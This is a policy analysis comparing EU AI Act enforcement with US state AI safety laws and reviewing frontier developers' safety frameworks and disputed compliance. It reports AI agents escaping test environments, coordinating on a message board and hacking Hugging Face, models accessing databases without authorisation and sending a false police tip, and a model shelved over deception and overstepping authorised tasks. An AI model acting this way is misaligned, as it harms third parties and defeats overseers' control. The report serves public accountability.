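By the time it releases a model, the developer must give the AI Office a "Model Report" that explains in detail why the risks are acceptable and what would invalidate that explanation. The report includes all relevant evaluation results and at least five random samples of what the model did in each evaluation. The samples let officials check whether a low score reflects a lack of ability or a badly designed test. If the AI Office thinks a developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends a shorter version without delay.

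A developer must get an independent external evaluation of its model before release, unless it shows that it qualifies for an exception. An evaluator counts as independent only if it doesn't depend on the developer financially or in other ways. After release, the developer must give enough outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

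The developer has to reassess its framework at least once a year, and sooner if there are signs that it is inadequate or that staff aren't following it. The developer must update the Model Report for each of its most capable models every six months, unless little has changed or a better model is about to replace it. If the developer deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its case for safety, it has to finish a new assessment before releasing the change.

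Some of these duties are lighter for a model that is no more dangerous than one that has already been through the process.

The Code also gives deadlines for the first report on a serious incident:

| What the model helped to cause | Days after the developer learns of the model's involvement |
| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft or escape of model weights | 5 |
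| A death | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 |

If a model escapes from a test and seriously breaches another company's computers, a developer that has signed the Code has five days to report it. California doesn't necessarily require a report. New York and Illinois are stricter than the Code about a death that counts as a critical safety incident, allowing only 72 hours to report it.

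### Who signed, and what must the others show?

The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed all of *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the smaller signatories probably have no model with systemic risk, so the safety commitments don't affect them. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta isn't on the list, and neither are Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

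Article 55 still applies to companies that haven't signed the Code. They can skip any particular step in the Code, but they have to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. A company could, for example, submit its own framework and test results and explain how they satisfy each of the four duties.

Signing the Code makes it easier to show compliance, but Samwald and colleagues state that following it is not "conclusive evidence" that a developer has met its legal obligations. A harmonised standard would offer more protection, but EN 18286 is for high-risk systems and doesn't cover Article 55.

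Because the Code is voluntary, a developer in the EU that departs from its own framework breaks a commitment under the Code, but would probably be fined only if it had also broken the Act. In California, departing from the framework is itself a violation. A developer that abandoned an unusually cautious promise might therefore face more legal trouble in California than in the EU.

### What the AI Office can do

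The AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", in which it discusses problems with a developer, according to European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. If that doesn't work, it has four main powers, which Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, summarises:

| Article | Power |
| --- | --- |
| 91 | Request documents and information |
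| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it |
| 93 | Order a developer to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| 101 | Impose fines |

Before issuing an order, the Commission usually holds a formal dialogue in which the developer can offer commitments. The Commission can then make those commitments binding, which is close to Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation.

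*Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) reproduces a regulation that took effect on 10 August 2026 and sets out how evaluations work. The Commission can ask for a model's weights and source code, and for at least as much access as the developer's own employees have. It can make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing, because a developer that learned which tests officials use might train its models to pass them. In urgent cases, the Commission can temporarily keep a model off the market on the basis of a preliminary finding.

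The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026)). The percentage sets the maximum for any company with turnover above €500 million. The Commission can also fine a developer for refusing access to a model or giving misleading answers. The developer has at least 21 days to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings, and the Commission normally has five years to impose a fine.

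### How the AI Office has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55. According to Cornelißen, more than 30 companies received requests, and most of them weren't already talking to the AI Office informally.

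In September, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report after its agents used a website in Graz, Austria, as a message board. The Commission wouldn't disclose when it received the report. The date matters because Article 55 requires developers to report serious incidents without undue delay, and OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew about the incident weeks before the company confirmed it publicly. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, told AI developers "to get their house in order" and pointed out that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

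The most important test so far concerns two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model broke into three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not name the companies, but confirmed that the AI Office had asked developers about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models.

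Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their release, and both incidents happened during tests. But Article 55 includes risks from a model's "development", which would mean little if the Act never applied before release. The exclusion would also be harder to rely on if the tested model was already on sale. If the lawyers are right, the Act has a serious gap, because a dangerous model can do damage before anyone outside the company uses it. California's law, despite its weaknesses, requires frameworks to address risks from internal use.

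By early December 2026, the AI Office seems to have used only one of its formal powers, the power to request information. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September. This probably wasn't a compulsory evaluation, since Anthropic had offered ENISA access to a Mythos model before the Commission's powers began.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

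The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, did not delay any of this. While the package was still being negotiated, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted that the proposed delays didn't directly affect the powers over general-purpose models. Those powers began on schedule.

The Omnibus did postpone a different planning duty, for providers of high-risk AI systems such as software that ranks job applicants. They will have to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them to an acceptable level, and keep doing so for as long as the system is in use. The duty now starts on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

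### A weak plan, faithfully followed

Suppose the developer with $2 billion in annual revenue has a new model that breaks into a practice network in 60% of attempts. Its framework restricts access only above 95%. Below that, the developer promises only that staff will review one in every 10,000 conversations for signs of hacking. The developer publishes the framework, runs every test, releases the model to everyone and reviews exactly that share of conversations.

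In California, the developer has done what the law requires. New York could ask the developer to describe the safeguard in more detail, but not to improve it. In Illinois, an auditor could confirm that the developer had substantially complied.

If the developer has signed the Code, the AI Office should receive a new framework at least a week or so before the release, and the Model Report by the day of the release. The Office could ask why a success rate of 94% would be acceptable and where the safety margin is. If rival developers block most hacking requests automatically, it could argue that occasional reviews are not state of the art. It could also test the model itself. If the Office concluded that the developer had not mitigated the risk, it could order stronger safeguards, restrict the model or fine the developer up to $60 million, about 11 days of the developer's revenue.

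| | European Union | California, New York and Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Must the developer make the risk acceptable? | Yes, but the law sets no numerical limit | No |
| Can the authority find the plan too weak? | Yes, if it fails to mitigate systemic risk | Only if it lacks a required topic or enough detail |
| Who sees the plan? | The AI Office sees all of it; the public sees a summary, where publication is necessary to deal with the risk | The public sees the framework, with some redactions |
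| Can the authority stop a release because the model is dangerous? | Yes | Not under these laws |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation; up to $3 million for later ones in New York and Illinois |

The public may learn more from the US laws, which require developers to publish the framework itself. A researcher in California could read about the 95% threshold and criticise it. In the EU, the published summary might leave out the threshold, so the public would depend more on the AI Office to notice the problem.

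Unlike HSE with an offshore safety case, the AI Office also doesn't have to approve the plan before the release. Unless officials intervened quickly, criminals could be using the model while the AI Office and the developer argued about whether its safeguards were adequate. The developer could also challenge an order in court, where the lack of a numerical limit would help its case.

The AI Office can legally require better safeguards, but it needs expert staff to know which ones to require. Its evaluation unit had 36 people just before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A report by the think tank Pour Demain, which Lawfare cites, recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

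## What do AI companies' safety frameworks promise?

The content of companies' safety frameworks matters a lot because US state law holds developers to them, and the EU's AI Office starts from those frameworks when it judges whether a model is safe enough.

Anthropic and OpenAI each have two documents. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) are voluntary. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* are meant to satisfy the law. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) seems to do both jobs. These appear to be the latest versions as of early December 2026:

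| Company | Document | Version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4, July 2026 |
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework | First published December 2025 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2, April 2025 |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | May 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | 1.1, July 2025 |
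| xAI | Risk Management Framework | August 2025 |

The dates for Meta and xAI come from a November 2025 comparison, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment*. Both framework versions are older than California's SB 53, so either company may have revised its framework since.

### The parts of a framework

A framework usually starts with a list of dangers. Google's list has chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and models that could speed up AI research or undermine human control.

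A company can also drop a danger from its list. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that OpenAI removed mass manipulation from its voluntary framework in April 2025. The EU's Code of Practice makes manipulation a compulsory topic, so OpenAI included it again in the legal document it published a year later. In that document, however, OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and sets no capability threshold, so it makes no testable promise about manipulation.

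For most other dangers, the companies do set thresholds. OpenAI has three tiers for cyberattacks, and a model reaches the top one if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI doesn't say how many systems count as "many". Google's cyber threshold is vaguer. A model reaches it if it helps with attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale".

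Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research looks more precise. A model crosses it if the model could replace the company's whole research staff at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. If models would normally improve ninefold in a year, doubling the speed would mean an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9), or two years of normal progress in one. But to apply this second test, someone has to estimate how fast AI would have improved without automation. Anthropic has revised the definition twice since February 2026 and says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

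Developers then run evaluations to find out how close a model is to each threshold. Google sets "alert thresholds" that a model should reach before the actual threshold. OpenAI treats a test result as the least a model can do, since users may later find ways to get more out of it. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, which is useful because it makes uncertainty a reason for more caution. In August 2026, for instance, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out "critical" cyber abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

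The companies are less specific about future safeguards. Anthropic lists the safeguards it already uses against chemical and biological weapons, such as filters and rewards for people who find ways around them, and promises to keep protections at least as strong. Google says it may wait until a model reaches a threshold before choosing specific safeguards. Waiting lets it use the newest methods, but nobody can judge in advance whether its safeguards will be good enough.

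The exceptions in a safety framework can matter more than its rules. Google DeepMind recommends a security level for each threshold, based on a scale from RAND. It considers a model's security acceptable if it meets that level or if, in its words, "we otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate". One possible reason for judging it adequate is that other companies protect similar models no better.

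Google may also consider rivals' models when it decides whether its safeguards against misuse are good enough. If a rival has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, criminals can use that one, so Google's release adds little danger. This reasoning is sound for any single release, but if every developer follows it, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them.

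At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" make the final decision. If they rely heavily on the argument that rivals' models are just as dangerous, they also need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees. Google leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a staff member at the research organisation GovAI, points out that Google doesn't say who can block a release or what happens when teams disagree.

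Every company can rewrite its framework without outside permission. Anthropic changed its policy four times in the five months after a major rewrite in February 2026. It publishes each new version by the day it takes effect, with a list of changes. OpenAI promises to publish material changes to its legal document, and the reasons for them, within 30 days, the same deadline California sets.

### Which promises could anyone test?

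xAI has one of the few numerical limits. According to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the company said it would not deploy a model that lies more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. The table compares that promise with several others:

| Promise | Could anyone tell if the company broke it? |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic will publish a risk report every three to six months | Yes, from the publication dates |
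| Anthropic will share the unredacted report with at least 200 employees | Employees or an auditor could, but the public couldn't |
| xAI won't deploy a model that lies more than half the time on MASK | Yes, by running the test, if people agree on which models the limit covers |
| Google will assess a new frontier model before its first outside release, unless the release is low-risk | An auditor could check the dates, but would have to judge whether the exception applied |
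| OpenAI won't deploy a model if the remaining risks "exceed acceptable risk levels" | Probably not, because OpenAI decides what is acceptable |
| Anthropic would "strongly consider pausing" even where its other commitments don't require it | No, because it could consider pausing and then carry on |

The easiest promises to test are mostly about procedure. OpenAI's promise not to deploy a model with unacceptable risks matters much more than a publication date, but proving that OpenAI had broken it would be very hard. Even numerical limits can be disputed. For example, xAI later said that its limit didn't cover a model designed for coding.

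### How the frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. The criteria are based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them with safeguards, and governance, meaning who decides and who checks.

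A company gets 0% on a criterion if its framework doesn't mention the subject, 25% for a partial treatment, 50% for a moderate one, 75% for a thorough one and 100% for an exemplary one. Scores of 10% and 90% are also possible. A commitment worded as "we will" scores higher than one worded as "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored governance, and two more then reviewed all the scores for consistency.

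| Company | Identifying | Analysing | Treating | Governance | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
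| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best of all twelve | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The last row shows that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. The gap between the best practice and the median is largest in governance, perhaps because companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while the science of measuring AI risks is still young.

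Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will tolerate, and most scored near zero on finding dangers that nobody has listed yet. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audits. Meta scored highest on describing how harm could happen. One of its scenarios is the "automated end-to-end compromise" of a company network that follows the best security practices. Testers could build a mock network and let the model attack it, but they would first have to agree on what the best practices are.

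The ranking is less informative than the individual scores. Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point only because of its scores on the governance criteria. Without those criteria, OpenAI would average about 33% and Anthropic 29%, and Google would tie with Meta. AI Lab Watch, which also considers evidence outside the frameworks, gave Google 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped G42, which ranked third, write its framework.

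The study also measures only what companies have written. A company can score well by making detailed promises it doesn't keep, and a careful company that writes little will score badly. Stelling and colleagues check whether a framework has thresholds, but not whether they are low enough, so the hypothetical developer that restricted its hacking model only above a 95% success rate could have earned a good mark for being specific. The scores are also becoming outdated. The revised study mentions Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite but still scores the previous version.

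Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are more useful to companies themselves than to outsiders trying to hold them to account. According to Gallagher's summary, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that the frameworks' effectiveness remains uncertain and that outsiders have done little to assess whether companies comply.

### Anthropic's two documents

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it cited its Responsible Scaling Policy as an example of the practices the law would formalise. But shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the law and kept the policy voluntary. It explained that the policy sets out what the company thinks best practice should be, even where this goes beyond or differs from the law.

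A company may have good reasons to keep two documents. Anthropic's policy is about dangers on the scale of "existential threats", while SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes much smaller disasters. A company might also want to try an ambitious idea without making it a legal duty.

Gallagher, whose article draws on work by the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks companies' safety policies, thinks Anthropic was minimising its legal commitments. In Gallagher's account, the compliance framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, so only the vague promises are enforceable. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the framework, because it is easy to follow. Stelling and colleagues, who had to choose one of the two documents to score, also found the voluntary policy more comprehensive.

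The voluntary policy could still have legal consequences. California could argue that it also fits SB 53's definition of a framework. Anthropic could also breach the ban on misleading statements by falsely saying that it had followed the policy, even if the policy itself isn't binding.

### The end of the promise to pause

In its original 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, in February 2026.

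Anthropic argues that a pause by one company could make the world less safe. If Anthropic stopped while others continued, it says, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. Its policy now separates what it plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic also has a public "roadmap" of safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments".

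Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it is clearly ahead of its rivals, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its significant lead. If every rival with such a model can make the same kind of strong argument, Anthropic will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. But it has not promised to wait if even one careless rival is close behind. That may well be the most likely situation, and the one in which keeping the old promise would have set Anthropic back the most.

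According to Gallagher, Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, also said that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities. Karnofsky didn't think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions, but the pressure is a real problem. Suppose a test result is ambiguous and a pause would cost the company $500 million a month. If crossing the threshold automatically triggers a pause, the staff who interpret the result will be under pressure to find that the model hasn't crossed it. They can more easily admit that they don't know if crossing it only triggers a public report.

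Gallagher draws the opposite lesson, that the old policy failed because it applied only to Anthropic, not because it was too strict. Both could be right. A mandatory pause for all developers would remove the fear of losing to rivals, but their staff would still have a reason to interpret ambiguous results in their employer's favour.

### Can a company keep a flexible plan honestly?

Anthropic's early experience gives some support to flexible plans. Its first policy required evaluations every three months, and in 2024 it finished one set three days late. Anthropic (2026) says the delay let staff do better tests, and the company extended the interval to six months. This was a sensible correction, but it also relaxed a rule the company had broken. An outsider could tell whether the change was justified only by looking at the tests. Anthropic admitted that some of them had not used basic techniques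 for getting the best performance out of a model.

Dean Ball, whom Gallagher cites as a defender of SB 53's approach, thinks the technology is changing too fast for legislators to define the best standards. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that auditors could hold a company to account by checking what it does, even without firm public promises.

A company can follow a flexible plan honestly, but outsiders need evidence that it has. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework dropped a safety commitment but added several duties to disclose information. Anthropic now has to publish regular risk reports, say when it has redacted something, and admit when it thinks a model poses significant risks, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. These duties make it easier to see what Anthropic is doing, but they don't oblige it to stop.

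### Does legal liability make promises vaguer?

Suppose a company is considering a promise to finish a certain test at least 14 days before every release. It makes ten releases a year and expects to meet that deadline 95% of the time. If the delays are independent, it has a 40% chance of breaking the promise at least once in a year. If it instead promises to test "at an appropriate time before release", it can run the same tests with almost no legal risk. Its lawyers will prefer the vaguer promise even if everyone at the company intends to be careful.

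The timing of Anthropic's compliance framework fits this explanation. OpenAI published its own legal document five months later. OpenAI (2026) says its voluntary framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements, and a company might well prefer to keep such practices out of an enforceable document.

But companies also weakened their promises when the law gave them no reason to. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI removed specific capability thresholds from its draft framework before publishing the final version in August 2025, months before SB 53 took effect. xAI's Grok 4 had already exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber evaluations. Google was also using phrases such as "if deemed necessary" before the law took effect. Anthropic removed its promise to pause from the voluntary document, so fear of a fine under SB 53 probably wasn't its main reason.

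The law can also make a document stronger. OpenAI's legal document restores manipulation to its list of dangers and clearly prohibits deploying a model with unacceptable risks, although OpenAI still decides what is acceptable.

A company's safety plan may be more detailed than the document it publishes. OpenAI describes its legal document as a public summary of the fuller framework it has for the EU's Code of Practice, so the AI Office may see details that the public doesn't. But in California the same document is the framework itself, so the state probably can't enforce a promise that appears only in the EU version.

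## Have AI companies followed their frameworks?

Watchdog groups have accused xAI, Google and OpenAI of releasing models in breach of their own safety frameworks. The accusation against xAI is the easiest to check because xAI had promised to stay below a numerical limit.

### xAI's limit on lying

xAI published its limit, a lying rate of 50% on the MASK test, in August 2025. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for writing software, which had a score of 71.9%, according to Gallagher. The Information reported the breach just after Governor Newsom signed SB 53. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, the group that had spotted it, thought xAI was trying to break its policy "quietly".

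xAI replied that the limit didn't cover a model designed for coding. There is something to this, since a tool that only completes lines of code has few chances to lie to anyone. But coding models often work as agents, which carry out long tasks and then report on what they have done, and a false report could hide a serious mistake. Gallagher argues that the risk of losing control of a model is, if anything, greater in this kind of work. And if xAI wanted to exempt coding models, it could have written the exemption into the framework a week earlier.

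California couldn't fine xAI because SB 53 was not yet in force. Under that law, the same release could have led to a fine of up to $1 million if a court had rejected xAI's reading of the limit.

xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%, just under the limit. (Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate", but it must be the share of lies, since a model that was honest 49% of the time would be over the limit.) On a test with 1,000 questions, chance alone typically moves a score near 50% by about 1.6 percentage points, so a model at 49% may be no more honest than one at 51%. The limit may have led xAI to make the later model more honest. It may also have led xAI to train the model for the test.

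### Google's Deep Think

Google's framework required a new evaluation when an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for difficult problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations for Deep Think. A spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the Midas Project asked again, Google added that it had done more safety evaluations and that these had found the update safe to release. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed a week later, with its own safety document. The Midas Project inferred that Deep Think had been running on the newer model all along.

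If that inference is right, Google gave a misleading answer about which model people were using. Even if it's wrong, Google had a problem, because its promise depended on how much performance improved, not on whether the underlying model was new, and a score that nearly triples is hard to call immaterial. ARC-AGI-2 doesn't measure dangerous abilities, so the jump doesn't show that Deep Think was unsafe, but it does give good reason to doubt that the old results still applied.

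Google says it evaluated the update, so it may have kept its promise without showing anyone the results. SB 53 would have required a transparency report by the day of release if Deep Think was a new or "substantially modified" model. Outsiders can't easily tell whether it was, because they don't know which model was running.

### OpenAI's "ambiguous" wording

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026, a few weeks after SB 53 took effect. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. According to Nolan, the framework requires safeguards to prevent such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without those safeguards.

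In the introduction to its safety report for the model, OpenAI said it was "activating associated safeguards". But Gallagher points out that later in the report, OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. OpenAI said the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that the company had meant to require these safeguards only if a model also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods.

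| Reading of the framework | Model has long-range autonomy | Model lacks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Midas Project's | Safeguards required | Safeguards required |
| OpenAI's | Safeguards required | Safeguards not required |

OpenAI's defence therefore works only if its reading is correct and the model lacked long-range autonomy. Critics dispute both. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the relevant documents and didn't find them ambiguous. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, who write about AI safety, agreed.

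OpenAI said that the model had not shown long-range autonomy in indirect tests and that an internal group of safety advisers had confirmed this. But it admitted that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led the rankings for completing tasks independently. If OpenAI had treated its uncertainty about autonomy as cautiously as it has treated uncertainty about other thresholds, it would have needed the safeguards even under its own reading of its framework.

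The critics seem to have the better argument, though a court might decide otherwise. Courts often read an unclear contract term against the party that wrote it. If they treated safety frameworks the same way, companies would have a reason to write clearly. But courts are also reluctant to punish someone for breaking an unclear rule, and if they applied that principle, a company could protect itself by writing vaguely.

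OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by rewriting the sentence before the release, which SB 53 allows. It put its clarification in the model's safety report instead. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. OpenAI says it is confident that it complied. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

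### A release that OpenAI held back

The best evidence that a company takes its plan seriously is a decision that costs it money. On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The problems reportedly included deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

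Three days before that report, OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models. The pause ended on 1 October, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

The Preparedness Framework may not have been the reason for either decision. "Company standards" could include requirements that aren't in any published document. OpenAI was also under unusual pressure that September, because its agents had attacked another company in July and several states were demanding explanations. A company under that pressure might hold back a deceptive model even without a framework. But the framework may have helped, because a company that has committed to testing is more likely to find the problem before release, and the staff who find it have a stronger case for delay.

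Outsiders also hear more about broken promises than kept ones. A watchdog can look up a released model's score, but if a company quietly cancels or repairs an unsafe model, nobody else may ever know. Three disputed releases are therefore very weak evidence of how often companies follow their frameworks.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment, reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. On 21 July, OpenAI announced the attack and called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI said its system had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to get into Hugging Face's servers.

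According to California's later complaint against OpenAI, around 1,200 agents used a shared message board, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, carrying out roughly 17,600 hostile actions in two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned about the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The California Attorney General alleges that in the preceding weeks, OpenAI had ignored or missed signs that its agents were already outside the test environment and misusing other people's resources.

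The attorney general also objects that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards when it trains and experiments with models. Developers can have a good reason to do this, because a model trained to refuse hacking requests may do badly on a hacking test even if it has the ability. But without those refusals, only the test environment and the people or programs monitoring the test can prevent an accident. A framework that requires testing for dangerous abilities can therefore create a new danger, unless it is just as strict about how staff run the tests.

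The evaluation group METR told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to control those models' behavior (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

After the attack, OpenAI disclosed more incidents, which CBS News covers in *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) mentions that OpenAI's systems tried to hack a university's digital library and accessed an Australian government healthcare database without authorisation. It also cites reports that Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder and got around a paywall protecting vote-count data in Georgia.

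### California's lawsuit

Officials in other states reacted before California sued. Pennsylvania's attorney general announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that 15 states were demanding answers from the company. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena in August. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served one on 30 September and filed the lawsuit on 16 November.

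Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. According to Headwaters Wire, the complaint accuses OpenAI of failing to set up the continuous, robust monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI misled the public and its customers by assuring them that it tested models in secure environments under constant oversight, while it continued experiments despite evidence that it couldn't contain them.

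OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents during testing more than 80 times, according to the complaint. (The figure in the state's press release is "at least 80".) If that is accurate, the company's containment failed repeatedly, but the total doesn't show how many of those events were serious. Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI has refused to provide the details needed to find out. He says it answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages it had sent to outsiders.

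OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said that since the attack, OpenAI has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from instructions. He also said OpenAI had worked constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to do so.

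The incidents at other companies give the first point some support, because it is harder to argue that OpenAI was unusually careless if no developer knows how to contain such agents reliably. But they don't rebut the charge of misleading the public, since a company that can't control its agents can still be honest about it. Publishing reports also isn't the same as answering a subpoena, because the company chooses what goes into a report. These are still allegations, which OpenAI can contest in court.

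### Why not use SB 53?

The state seems not to have sued under SB 53, although that law requires developers to follow their frameworks. The complaint's caption cites only the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unfair and deceptive business practices, and a law on public nuisances. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a summary of the complaint posted on the forum LessWrong, likewise describes claims of deception, unfair practices and public nuisance. According to Headwaters Wire, the state wants $2,500 per violation, which is the penalty under the Unfair Competition Law, not the $1 million available under SB 53.

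That wouldn't mean that OpenAI complied with it. The state had several practical reasons to prefer the older laws:

| | SB 53 | Unfair competition and public nuisance law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which promises matter? | Those in the legally required framework | Any misleading statement to the public, including one in a voluntary policy |
| What harm must be at stake? | Mostly "catastrophic risk", with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | Much smaller harms can be enough |
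| Can a court order the company to change its practices? | SB 53 doesn't provide for it | Yes |
| Can the state take the profits? | SB 53 doesn't provide for it | The state is asking for this |

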